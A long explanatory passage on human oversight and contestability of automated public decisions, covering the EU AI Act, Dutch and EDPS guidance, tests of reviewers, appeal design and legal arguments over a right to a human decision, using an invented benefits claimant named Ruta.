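The reviewer and the software may also share an aim. In another example from the Dutch draft, a company that handles claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers that decisions shouldn't favour policyholders too often. The reviewers and the algorithm would then make correlated errors because of this shared instruction rather than because of training data.

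There is some evidence that reviewers favour their employer's interests. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that feature. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Participants tended to put the company's interests first, whether or not anyone had stated them. Giving reviewers authority, time and training would not solve this, since they could still use all three for the employer's benefit.

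A common remedy is to add a second reviewer. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer before confirming or challenging it is in much the same position as Ruta's clerk, with a verdict already on the screen. EDPS describes a parallel version in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. This makes them independent of each other, though not of their employer, and it doubles the work. The five reviewers with 4,750 escalated cases would again have 3.8 minutes each per case.

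### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The guides are advisory. EDPS says its checklist is not a formal test of compliance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several organisations that commented on the Dutch draft asked what legal status it would have. The EU's AI Act will make some of the same conditions binding for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit checks and eligibility for public benefits.

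Article 14 is mainly about how developers build these systems. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

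| Condition | Where the Dutch tool covers it | Where the Spanish criteria cover it | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Process | Competence | Power to override and interrupt |
| Information | Human; technology and design | Means | Ability to interpret outputs and know the system's limits |
| Competence | Human; governance | Preparation and training | Competence and training |
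| Time | Process | Means | Only by implication, as "support" |
| Place before harm | Process | Means | Partly, through the power to interrupt |
| Independence | Human; process | Independence and diligence | Not as a general requirement |

Time and independence are the weakest entries in the last column, and a developer can't supply either. The developer can build an override button, but the agency decides whether the clerk handles 40 files a day or 400.

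None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them just before that date (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although a special rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2026 recruitment tool for years without Article 14 applying to it.

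### Why an override rate misleads on its own

An organisation can meet all six conditions on paper, so it needs to check whether its reviewers actually correct mistakes. The simplest measure is how often they override the software. This rate can be little more than a starting point for further investigation, which is how Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends using it.

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 decisions, of which the software got 50 wrong. Both teams override 50 decisions.

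| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 5 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 90 |

Both have an override rate of 5%. Team A removes four fifths of the errors, while Team B nearly doubles them.

A high override rate is hard to interpret too, since many overrides may come from a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing screen, as DLA Piper notes. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found a low rate, with officers following its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. That could be a sensible response to a good tool. Testing this would require knowing how often the tool was wrong and whether officers rejected its recommendation in those cases.

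Other figures are easy to collect and help a little. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring reaction times, rates of disagreement between reviewers, and errors in a sample of logged decisions. The sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so that the agency can find people it wrongly approved as well as people it wrongly refused, like Ruta.

### Planted errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers mistakes the organisation already knows about. The Dutch draft calls this "mystery shopping". The controller slips misleading data or wrong outputs into the reviewers' normal work and checks whether they object. The EDPS checklist recommends the same test, provided it doesn't harm the reviewers' work or affect real people, and recommends recording both accuracy and speed.

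Airport security offers a working model for testing reviewers. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. According to the EDPS, this keeps screeners alert, gives them practice and measures their performance.

Ruta's agency could take 30 old appeals that it now knows it should have granted, change the names, attach a recommendation to reject, and mix them into its five clerks' files over a month. It would have to stop any resulting letters before they went out. If the clerks catch 12 of the 30, the detection rate is 40%.

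With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors caught runs from roughly 25% to 58%, so the clerks may be missing three quarters of such errors or fewer than half. If the agency then put the payslip on the screen and repeated the test with 30 new cases, the clerks might catch 18, a rise from 40% to 60%. Even if the change had no effect, a difference at least as large as that would occur by chance about one time in eight. If the first test had used 300 planted errors and the clerks had caught 120, the interval would have been narrower, from 35% to 46%.

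The average may also obscure differences between clerks. If each clerk received six of the 30 errors and one caught all six, the other four caught six of the remaining 24, or 25%. It would be worth finding out what the first clerk does differently before retraining everybody.

Planting more errors takes more preparation and also makes the test less representative of normal work. Five clerks with 400 files a day each handle 40,000 a month, and at one wrongful rejection in 200, about 200 of those files contain a real error. Thirty planted errors barely change that, but 300 would raise the total to 500, or one file in 80. Clerks who find mistakes more often have more reason to look for them, so the test would measure more careful work than the agency normally gets. Airports want that extra care and keep the test running all the time. An agency that runs it for a month and then stops should expect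 the detection rate to fall again.

The result depends even more on which errors the agency plants. A clerk will spot an income of 11,000 euros for a part-time cleaner much more easily than a payment that covers two months. If most of the planted errors are like the first, clerks will score well and the agency will learn little about people like Ruta. Successful appeals are a good source of realistic errors, though they don't include the kinds of mistake that nobody has appealed. The agency should also plant some unusual cases in which the software was right. Otherwise a clerk who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

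### A decision made without seeing the output

Planted errors show whether reviewers catch known mistakes. An organisation can find out how much the software sways reviewers in ordinary cases by having them decide some cases without it. The Dutch draft suggests asking a reviewer to make several decisions before the algorithm gives any input and then comparing the two. The EDPS checklist also recommends testing reviewers periodically without the system's support.

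Suppose the agency takes 200 appeals that its software has recommended rejecting and gives each to two clerks with the full file, choosing at random which of the two sees the recommendation. The clerks who don't see it grant 24 appeals, while those who do grant nine. The difference suggests that the recommendation is changing clerks' decisions, but not whether it makes them better or worse. To find that out, an experienced caseworker has to decide the appeals on which the clerks disagreed, based on the evidence. At 10 minutes per file, the two sets of decisions would take 4,000 minutes, about a ninth of the monthly budget in the earlier example, plus the caseworker's time.

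The test is informative even if the reviewer can't complete it. If the agency had hidden the three systems' outputs from Ruta's clerk, the screen would have been blank. A reviewer who can't decide a case without the software's answer has no basis for disagreeing with it. The agency could discover this in an afternoon, without statistics, by asking a clerk to decide one appeal with the outputs hidden.

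Some organisations might make it a permanent routine for reviewers to record their own view before they see the output. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to do this. It suits work where a few minutes' delay does no harm. The controller then has a continuous record of where reviewers and software disagree, and of whether the reviewer then deferred to the software. But the routine uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so a controller with 100,000 cases will probably do it only for a sample.

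### Comparison with reversals by outside bodies

The tests so far rely on the organisation's own idea of the right answer. If the agency wrongly believed that its rules counted wages in the month they arrived, it would never plant Ruta's case as an error, and its experienced caseworker would uphold the refusal. A court, an ombudsman or an independent dispute body can expose that kind of mistake.

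As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, a reversal rate covers only the refusals that people challenged. The agency could estimate the error rate among unchallenged refusals by sending a random 100 of them to a tribunal or another outside reviewer.

Reversals also have different causes, which point to different conditions. The reviewer may have had the right document and overlooked it, which suggests a lack of time or competence. The document may have been in an archive that the reviewer couldn't see. The decision subject may have produced it only at the hearing, in which case the reviewer did nothing wrong. Or the tribunal may have read the rule differently, and then every reviewer in the agency has been making the same mistake. DLA Piper recommends treating repeated successful appeals as a reason to fix the process as well as the individual decisions. Counting reversals by cause would show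 the agency what to fix.

### What organisations have made public

EDPS relays a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that institutions should share the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. The VioGén audit is a partial example, since it measured how often officers agreed with the tool but, as EDPS reports it, not how often they caught its mistakes.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch authority that wrote the guidance, has also asked the country's tax administration, the Belastingdienst, about its practice. The Belastingdienst used more than 100 tools to select people and businesses for checks. *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the authority's letter to the responsible minister, reports that by the administration's own account, human intervention was missing in some cases, or the administration didn't know whether there was any. The letter notes that the law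 doesn't always require it, for example where a selection has no significant effect. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed as a concern that it had not yet been able to demonstrate meaningful human intervention in every case. Testing its reviewers with planted errors would have been premature, because it was still finding out which of its processes had reviewers.

In a wider study published that December, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 86 Dutch public service bodies, 36 of which completed it, and held group interviews with 11. All 11 said they checked their selection tools periodically, though for some this meant only making sure the software still worked. The researchers did not examine the tools in use, and they called their survey findings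 only indicative because so few bodies had replied.

Many of the bodies told Drouen and colleagues that a risk score determines only whose file an official opens, and that the official then judges the file on its merits. The experiments on deference give some reason to doubt this, and it would be easy to check. The Dutch authority's draft suggests mixing the people the algorithm selected with randomly chosen people it did not select. If officials didn't know which group a file came from, a body could compare how they treated similar files with and without the label.

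## How can a decision system be designed so that people can contest it?

Under Almada's contestability by design, people can dispute how a system works from the first plans through daily use, including the steps that run before a person reviews a case. The usual alternative is to add an appeals form after launch. In Ruta's case, software had dropped the line about her March wages before her file reached the clerk. A better clerk might have fetched the payslip, but the agency could also have designed the earlier steps to keep the line.

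The stage matters because an appeal usually concerns one decision, while many faults come from earlier choices. If Ruta's agency had shown its list of payslip fields to a few people with irregular pay before it bought the software, one of them would probably have asked about late wages.

### Five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues built a framework for this approach by collecting proposals from 19 papers. It has five features for the system itself:

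| Feature | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the software can do alone, such as a check by an outside system |
| Interactive control | Ways to correct or override a decision, or to add context to the data behind it |
| Explanations | Notice that there has been a decision, the reasons for it and how to dispute it |
| Human review and intervention requests | A way for decision subjects, or others acting for them, to question a decision and get a response |
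| Tools for scrutiny | Documents and performance figures that let outsiders judge the system as a whole |

The six practices are for the organisation that develops or runs the system. The examples here apply them to Ruta's agency:

| Practice | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in advance | Planning | The agency works out whom a wrong refusal would harm, and won't accept software that people can't contest |
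| Agonistic development | Planning and design | Claimants and benefits advisers argue with the developers about what counts as income |
| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Testers enter claims with late, missing and double wages |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Daily use | Staff use successful appeals to find and fix faults |
| Risk mitigation | Throughout | Clerks and claimants learn what the software can't tell from a payment record |
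| Third-party oversight | Throughout | An ombudsman inspects the system, including parts the supplier keeps secret |

"Agonistic" means that developers treat disagreement as useful and give people a place to argue, without expecting consensus. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a one-off consultation can turn into "participation theater". They also doubt the value of certification for AI systems, which is usually voluntary and run for profit, and has not been shown to raise public trust much.

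The framework is more a collection of ideas than a tested method. Many of the 19 papers were theoretical, and Alfrink and colleagues left testing to later work. The framework also assumes there is time for a dispute, so it suits benefit claims better than a car that may need its driver to take over within seconds.

Some working systems already have several of these features. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam enforces paid parking. Cars with cameras patrol the streets, and software reads number plates and checks a national register for a payment or permit. If there is still no payment five minutes after the scan, an inspector looks at four photographs to check that the software read the plate correctly and that the driver wasn't unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter. Drivers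 have six weeks to appeal against a fine on a website that shows photographs of the plate and the surroundings. Another service will object for them free of charge.

The inspector and the driver can therefore argue about the same evidence, which Ruta and her clerk could not. The photographs don't settle every dispute, and a driver who paid but mistyped one letter of the plate would need to show a receipt. The researchers also made a video of a more contestable version and discussed it with 17 civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam. The main difficulties they identified were getting a representative group of residents to take part, fitting the new procedures into the city's existing democratic ones, and finding enough capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly.

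### A record at every step

A controller can't investigate a disputed decision if it doesn't know what the software did. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the time, so that someone can trace and reproduce each result. Even a simple internal log could be a big improvement, they add. In a chain, each system needs its own record. For Ruta's claim, the records might have looked like this:

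| Step | Input | Model and rule | Output | Missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | April payment of 2,200 euros | Version 4.1, refuse above 80% | 92%, refuse | Month in which she earned the money |
| Checking | The same April payment | Version 2.0, allow refusal above 80% | 90%, allow | Month in which she earned the money |
| Appeal | Letter and payslip | Version 1.3, compare total pay | Totals match, reject | Two payslip lines that list pay by month |

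The last column goes beyond the framework, but a chain needs it because each step can lose information that a later reviewer would want. Software can list the lines of a document that it didn't copy and compare the evidence on file with the parts of the benefit rule, though it can't list every fact it lacks. The input column would also have shown the clerk that all three systems relied on a single payment.

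The version number matters when the software changes. Suppose the supplier updates the scoring model in June, and the new version gives Ruta's claim only 60%. Without a record of the old version, the agency couldn't explain why it had refused her, or find other people whom the old model refused but the new one would not.

A decision can be well recorded and still be wrong. The agency could use a good record to reproduce Ruta's refusal perfectly, getting 92% every time, even if the refusal was wrong. The records also contain a lot of personal data, so the agency has to protect them and eventually delete them, but only after the time for appeals has passed. Otherwise, people who appeal could lack the evidence they need, as in Canada, where Chinook doesn't keep the notes that would show how visa officers reached a decision.

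### Reasons that a person can answer

Alfrink and colleagues want explanations to include a justification as well as a description. A description covers how the system reached its result, while a justification covers why the result is right under a rule that exists outside the system. The agency could have given Ruta any of these reasons:

- "Your claim scored 92%, and our limit is 80%."
- "Your April payment of 2,200 euros contributed most to your score."
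- "This benefit is for people who earn less than 1,500 euros in a month. You earned 2,200 euros in April."

All the statements about the score are true, but they give Ruta little to dispute. The agency chose the 80% limit, so exceeding it doesn't show that she fails the income test. The last reason is the most useful of the three because it contains a false statement that Ruta would notice at once. She could reply that she earned half the money in March.

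Software that writes fluently could state that Ruta earned 2,200 euros in April without any evidence of when she earned the money. Each fact in a justification should therefore come with its source. If the agency had to cite a document for that claim, it would find that it didn't have one.

People seem to want this kind of reason. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter from their own city. It said an AI-assisted process had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, and warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024.

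The participants then saw an information sheet about the system, including the factors that had raised their risk score. For example, the street code had added 3.87, and a factor for whether the report was anonymous had added 2.5. Everyone most wanted to know why the city had picked them out, but they couldn't learn that from these numbers. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

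How much more participants wanted to know depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the system worked. People with some technical knowledge wanted to ask about data, privacy and bias, and those with experience of fairness in AI also asked about the model and its development. A short reason with optional detail would suit all of them. A few said they wouldn't have read the sheet outside the interview, but some began to doubt the system only after reading it. An adviser who reads such details for many clients may therefore find problems that individual claimants would miss.

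An explanation can also be interactive. Alfrink and colleagues describe tools that let people change the inputs and see how the result changes. Ruta could enter 1,100 euros for each month and find that she qualifies, but only if the tool has a field for the month in which she earned the money. If the agency built the tool from the same list of fields as its software, the tool would lack that field too.

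### Reaching a person, and who does the work

Ruta could explain by phone in ten seconds that the payment included her March wages, and a caseworker could ask which document shows it. The same exchange might take weeks by letter. A phone call is also closer to the dialogue that Sarra thinks contesting a decision requires. Alfrink and colleagues recommend live communication with decision-makers partly because appeals otherwise put too much of the burden on the people affected. They also suggest letting those people have someone else represent them.

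The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed generally preferred a human reviewer, who could handle unclear situations and had the power to change the result. They hoped for someone who would listen and help find a solution. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city knew much more about the system than they did.

They still thought it unfair that they had to contest the AI's mistakes, which they agreed weren't their responsibility to correct, and a few wanted compensation for their time. The burden was heaviest for someone who had never rented out the home, since it is hard to prove that no tourists stayed there. The invented letter made this harder by offering the recipient a chance to explain "this violation", as if the city had already proved it.

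One participant suggested that the city should contact people before sending a warning, discuss why the system had flagged them and, if it was a mistake, stop the system from flagging them again. The person would still have to respond, but to a question rather than an accusation, and without the threat of a penalty. An agency could take on more of the work by asking Ruta's employer about the pay period, but some claimants would object because they don't want their employer to know they have applied for benefits.

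The interviews probably understate the problem. All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. Someone who struggles with official letters may need more help than they did and be less likely to ask for it.

### Finding one fault in many complaints

Few people appeal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed, so a system that corrects only disputed decisions will leave most of its errors in place. Pooling complaints can also help people who did not file one.

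Suppose late wages cause 300 wrongful refusals a month and 60 of these people appeal. If the agency divides the appeals evenly among five clerks, each clerk sees only 12 of them among 8,000 files that month, and none is likely to notice a pattern. If someone lists all 60 together, the fault is obvious. The agency can then search its records for refused claims with no wages in one month and about twice the usual amount in the next. That search should find most of the other 240 people, along with some whose pay really did double.

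Pooling complaints works only if the agency sorts them by the specific problem each one describes. Its software filed Ruta's letter under "disputes income figure", a category that might cover thousands of letters about typing errors, missing payslips and former jobs. A reviewer who grants an appeal should record the cause, such as "payment covers two months". Pooling also can't reveal a fault that nobody complains about, so the agency still has to check a random sample of its refusals.

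The agency may not be the best organisation to do the pooling, since it can ignore what it finds. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. For benefit claims, publishing only a count of successful appeals by cause would reveal less about people's finances. Some participants in Yurrita's interviews imagined a citizen-run group that would compare cases and look for repeated errors. One said that people who had received the same letter might together discredit the system, but that someone who knew no other recipients wouldn't start by trying to do that. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public authorities could fund such groups while leaving them independent.

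### Ruta's claim in a redesigned chain

In a redesigned chain, the scoring system can grant Ruta's claim but can't refuse it. It scores the claim at 92% again because the April payment hasn't changed, and it records that payment as its only evidence of her income.

The checker no longer produces a score of its own. It compares the evidence with each part of the benefit rule and finds nothing to show when Ruta earned the money, so the agency asks her before making any decision, "We have a record that you received 2,200 euros in April. Did you earn all of it that month?" She can reply online, by phone or through an adviser. She says no and attaches the payslip.

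The next system finds the two lines on the payslip, calculates 1,100 euros for each month and grants the claim. No reviewer has looked at it, and Ruta hasn't had to appeal.

Suppose the payslip shows only the total. The software can't grant the claim, so a reviewer gets Ruta's reply, the payslip and the record of each step. The scores stay hidden until the reviewer has noted a first view. The reviewer phones Ruta, who finds a bank statement that shows no wages in March and a text message from her employer apologising for the delay. The reviewer grants the claim, records the cause as "payment covers two months", and adds that entry to the others from the same month. If the reviewer had refused the claim, they would have had to answer her point about March in the letter.

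| | Original chain | Redesigned chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruta | Learns of the refusal, then appeals | Answers a question before any decision |
| Scoring system | Refuses above 80% | Grants the claim or passes it on |
| Checker | Scores the same payment again | Looks for missing evidence |
| Appeals software | Extracts the total and drafts a rejection | Finds the relevant lines, and may grant but not reject |
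| Reviewer | Confirms three verdicts in a minute | Examines the evidence and can phone her |
| Agency | Closes the file | Looks for other people with the same problem |

The design still depends on people noticing omissions. If the developers left the month out of their version of the benefit rule, the checker wouldn't test for it, and the agency would refuse Ruta much as before. The framework therefore includes claimants in the planning and testers who enter unusual claims, since either group could catch the omission.

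Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. The agency would need 56 reviewers to spend 10 minutes on each of the 40,000 appeals that the five clerks now handle every month. Six reviewers could handle about 4,300, so earlier steps would have to settle almost nine in ten disputes. Questions and clear reasons might settle some of them, but the agency could also reduce appeals to that level by making people give up.

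### An experiment with harder appeals

In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when appealing takes more effort. They worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit picture forum with more than 29 million members. Banned users could appeal with a single sentence, while the moderators had to look into each user's history and often faced abuse.

The researchers built software that replied to each appeal with a form. Users had to describe the rule they had broken, what had led to it and how they might behave in future, and identify which of five comments the forum would allow. The form typically took about five minutes, and the software hid the appeal until the user finished it. Moderators then made every decision themselves. For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 users who appealed to either the form or the usual process.

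| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, but they granted nearly as many appeals as they did without it. Users were more likely to finish the form if their first message resembled successful past appeals. Nine percent of users who had sent abusive messages finished it, compared with 33% of the others. The moderators liked the extra information and asked to keep the system for all ban appeals.

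These results are good for overworked volunteers but less reassuring about the people who abandoned their appeals. About 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals (five in six) were not abusive. Atreja and colleagues suggest that some came from spam bots. They also acknowledge that the English-language form may have put off people who speak English as a second language, but they collected no information about users' backgrounds. Moderators answered a larger share of the appeals they saw, 80% compared with 60%, but the share of everyone who appealed and got an answer fell from 60% to 24%.

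Too few appeals were granted to rule out a serious fall in the success rate, either. The rate was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, which would halve the success rate, to a rise of about 2.5 points.

Granting an appeal doesn't necessarily correct a mistake either. The moderators were more willing to reinstate people who apologised and showed they knew the rules. That makes sense for users who did break a rule, but an innocent user would have to apologise for something they didn't do. The researchers' measure of a promising appeal has the same limitation, because it reflects which appeals moderators had granted before.

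In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though almost all the ban messages gave a reason. The researchers then added a question that made users copy the reason from the message. A controller that sends a clear explanation can't assume that people have read or understood it.

Ruta's agency could use the experiment's finding that a few questions at the start can save a reviewer's time by collecting the right facts. The agency should ask only for facts that could decide the claim, such as the pay period, and it shouldn't hide the appeal of someone who doesn't answer. Someone who gives up on a rent claim may lose a home, a more serious loss than on r/pics, where people who give up can still look at the pictures.

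### Fair treatment and correct outcomes

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment that drew ideas from the 21 interviews about holiday rentals. The 223 participants read about a city that used AI to look for illegal rentals. In some versions the AI decided alone whether to send a warning, and in others a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. The researchers also varied the kind of model and whether its data came from public registers or cameras.

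Participants rated the process with a civil servant as more capable, as having more integrity, and as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also rated it as clearly more benevolent, although on a scale from −3 to 3 the average was negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. The kind of model made no clear difference overall, even though 20 of the 21 interviewees had judged the system's integrity partly by whether it applied rules or calculated probabilities. The factors people mention in interviews may therefore not affect their ratings.

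A human's presence doesn't always have this effect. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) includes an earlier experiment about loan applications, in which explanations and a way to appeal improved people's views of how fair the information and the procedure were. There was no evidence that human oversight did the same, but the human supervised only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. People may respond better to a human who makes every final decision, though the two studies also measured people's views differently.

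In both experiments people judged a description, and nobody's rental or loan depended on the result. The agency could describe Ruta's original appeal in almost the same words as the better-rated version, since software assessed it and an officer made the final decision. Readers might well consider the original appeal fairer than the redesigned chain, in which software alone grants her claim, even though only the redesigned chain would have paid her rent.

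People's sense of fairness still matters, because a review is partly meant to give them a hearing. But it can't replace checking the outcomes, and it could even make errors harder to find. If a friendly caseworker phones everyone the agency wrongly refuses, more of them may accept the refusal. Satisfaction would then rise and appeals would fall, but the agency would have made the same number of errors and would have fewer complaints to help it find them.

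## Is a human reviewer the right safeguard?

Suppose Ruta's agency gives its reviewers the payslip, ten minutes for each file and full authority, and then compares their decisions with those of new appeals software. On the same 10,000 appeals, the reviewers get 500 wrong and the software gets 200 wrong. The agency should then let the software decide, unless there is a reason other than accuracy to have a person do it. Keeping a reviewer to check the software might not help, since people who overrule a more accurate system often make the results worse.

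Legal scholars have offered several answers to this question. Some think people are owed a human judge whatever the error rate, while others think they are owed only a well-tested decision. A third group is less interested in the choice between human and machine than in how organisations use human reviewers to excuse bad systems, or hire reviewers without deciding what their job is.

### A judge who could stand in your place

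In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accepted that people can catch errors that machines miss, but expected this argument for human judgment to weaken as technology improved. They based their own argument on democratic equality, arguing that people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the two sides could in some meaningful sense have swapped places. They called this role-reversibility.

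The paper's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft judges knowing that they could one day be accused of theft and face a jury of neighbours. Software can't go to prison, so it can't judge in this way, however accurate it is. The paper adds that the law will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be put on trial.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call this a "deontic" reason, meaning a duty that holds even if breaking it would produce better results. Someone who accepts it for benefit appeals has to accept the 300 extra errors in the agency's test. But the article defends human judgment only in "certain spheres", and an income test is very different from a criminal trial.

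Ruta's original clerk was role-reversible, since a clerk can lose a job and need help with the rent. But the clerk spent a minute confirming the software's conclusion. Role-reversibility protects people only if the person who could end up in Ruta's place also does the judging. It is also unclear how realistic the possibility of swapping places must be. For example, a judge who owns two houses could in theory be evicted from a rented flat, but probably gives that possibility little thought.

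The most direct reply is Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), which argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. With human judges the ideal and the ends go together, but with AI judges one may be present without the other. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear. A human official who is exempt from a harsh rule may apply it carelessly. Software has no personal stake in the rule, so perhaps outside testing could achieve the same end, though somebody would also have to test for the interests of the agency that owns the software. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not advocate AI judges, and *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) offers a separate argument against them.

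Henderson and Brennan-Marquez answered that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. Machines might therefore help produce more just outcomes and still be poor at mercy.

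The position is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others. A judge who sentences a thief can choose to be lenient, but a benefits clerk usually has no power to pay someone who doesn't qualify. Ruta did qualify, and she needed someone to apply the rule correctly. Even where officials can be merciful, they may show more mercy to people who write moving letters, and it is hard to say whether that inequality is a flaw in mercy or an inherent part of it.

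Adding more automated reviewers doesn't meet this demand, because none of them can be evicted. Software could still check a human reviewer's work, for example by flagging that the reviewer hasn't opened the payslip, because the person would still make the decision.

*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines "simulated judgments", in which language models help to write a court's opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This newer practice is harder to classify. A judge who decides first and then asks for a draft has judged in Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's sense. If the judge instead reads a persuasive draft and finds nothing wrong with it, it is less clear that they have done more than Ruta's clerk did, although they too could have stood in the defendant's place.

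### A right to a well-tested decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) takes the opposite view, starting from a case much like Ruta's. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being", in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, looked into it. Huq presents the case as a powerful example of what people fear, but argues that it doesn't justify a general right to have a human decide.

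People choose the data and goals for nearly every system, so some human involvement is already present. Huq therefore argues that a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgment after the software has classified the person. The question is what purpose that later judgment would serve.

The purpose of a human reviewer might be accuracy, but Huq points out that American courts don't promise anyone a correct decision, even in criminal cases. They promise a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and software can often do that better. He cites a study of domestic violence cases estimating that using software to guide release decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders from 20% to 10%. Huq takes seriously the concern that software may spread its errors unfairly between groups, but observes that human decisions can have the same fault and more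 errors overall.

The later human review might instead serve people's wish to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that the law values participation for its own sake, since most criminal defendants are represented by lawyers and the law mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. This is one of his weaker arguments, because a defendant who stays silent while a lawyer speaks still has a human judge listening, which is what a right to a human decision would protect.

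Huq also thinks the right is a poor tool for restraining powerful organisations, because it depends on scattered individuals to use it. The low appeal rates among American patients support him on this point. He prefers frequent audits. In 2020 he wrote that there was no strong evidence of automation bias for machine learning. Such evidence now exists, but it arguably helps his case because it makes human reviewers look less reliable.

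Huq tentatively suggests replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Such a decision would come from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means that events given a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. He leaves most of the details for later work. The industry standard is a weak point when one machine checks another, because both can meet it and still make the same errors, so the right would have to cover the whole chain of systems.

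Huq has also argued that individual appeals can make things worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. Suppose software grades 10,000 pupils and marks 500 of them too low. One hundred of those pupils appeal, and so do 400 whose grades were right. Teachers correct 80 of the 100 but also raise 100 of the 400, so the number of wrong grades rises from 500 to 520. Huq concludes that review should cover the tool's overall performance and how to improve it, as well as single cases.

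That makes sense for the school system but less sense for the 80 pupils, each of whom would have kept a wrong grade without an appeal. Similarly, Catherine Taylor would not have got housing through an audit that improved next year's background checks. A controller can both hear individual appeals and audit the tool.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who supports Huq's conclusion, expects public opinion to move the same way. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time demand that governments use AI. Some proposals already go further than a right to be judged well by a machine. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues for automated arbitration on the grounds that it is predictable, efficient and very cheap. Automation is easier to justify in arbitration than in a benefits office, because the parties normally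 agree to arbitration in advance. Two companies disputing an invoice can choose a cheap procedure, but Ruta can't take her claim to another agency. The EU's Digital Omnibus proposal would also make it easier to leave decisions to software, but without the right to a tested decision that Huq would give people in exchange.

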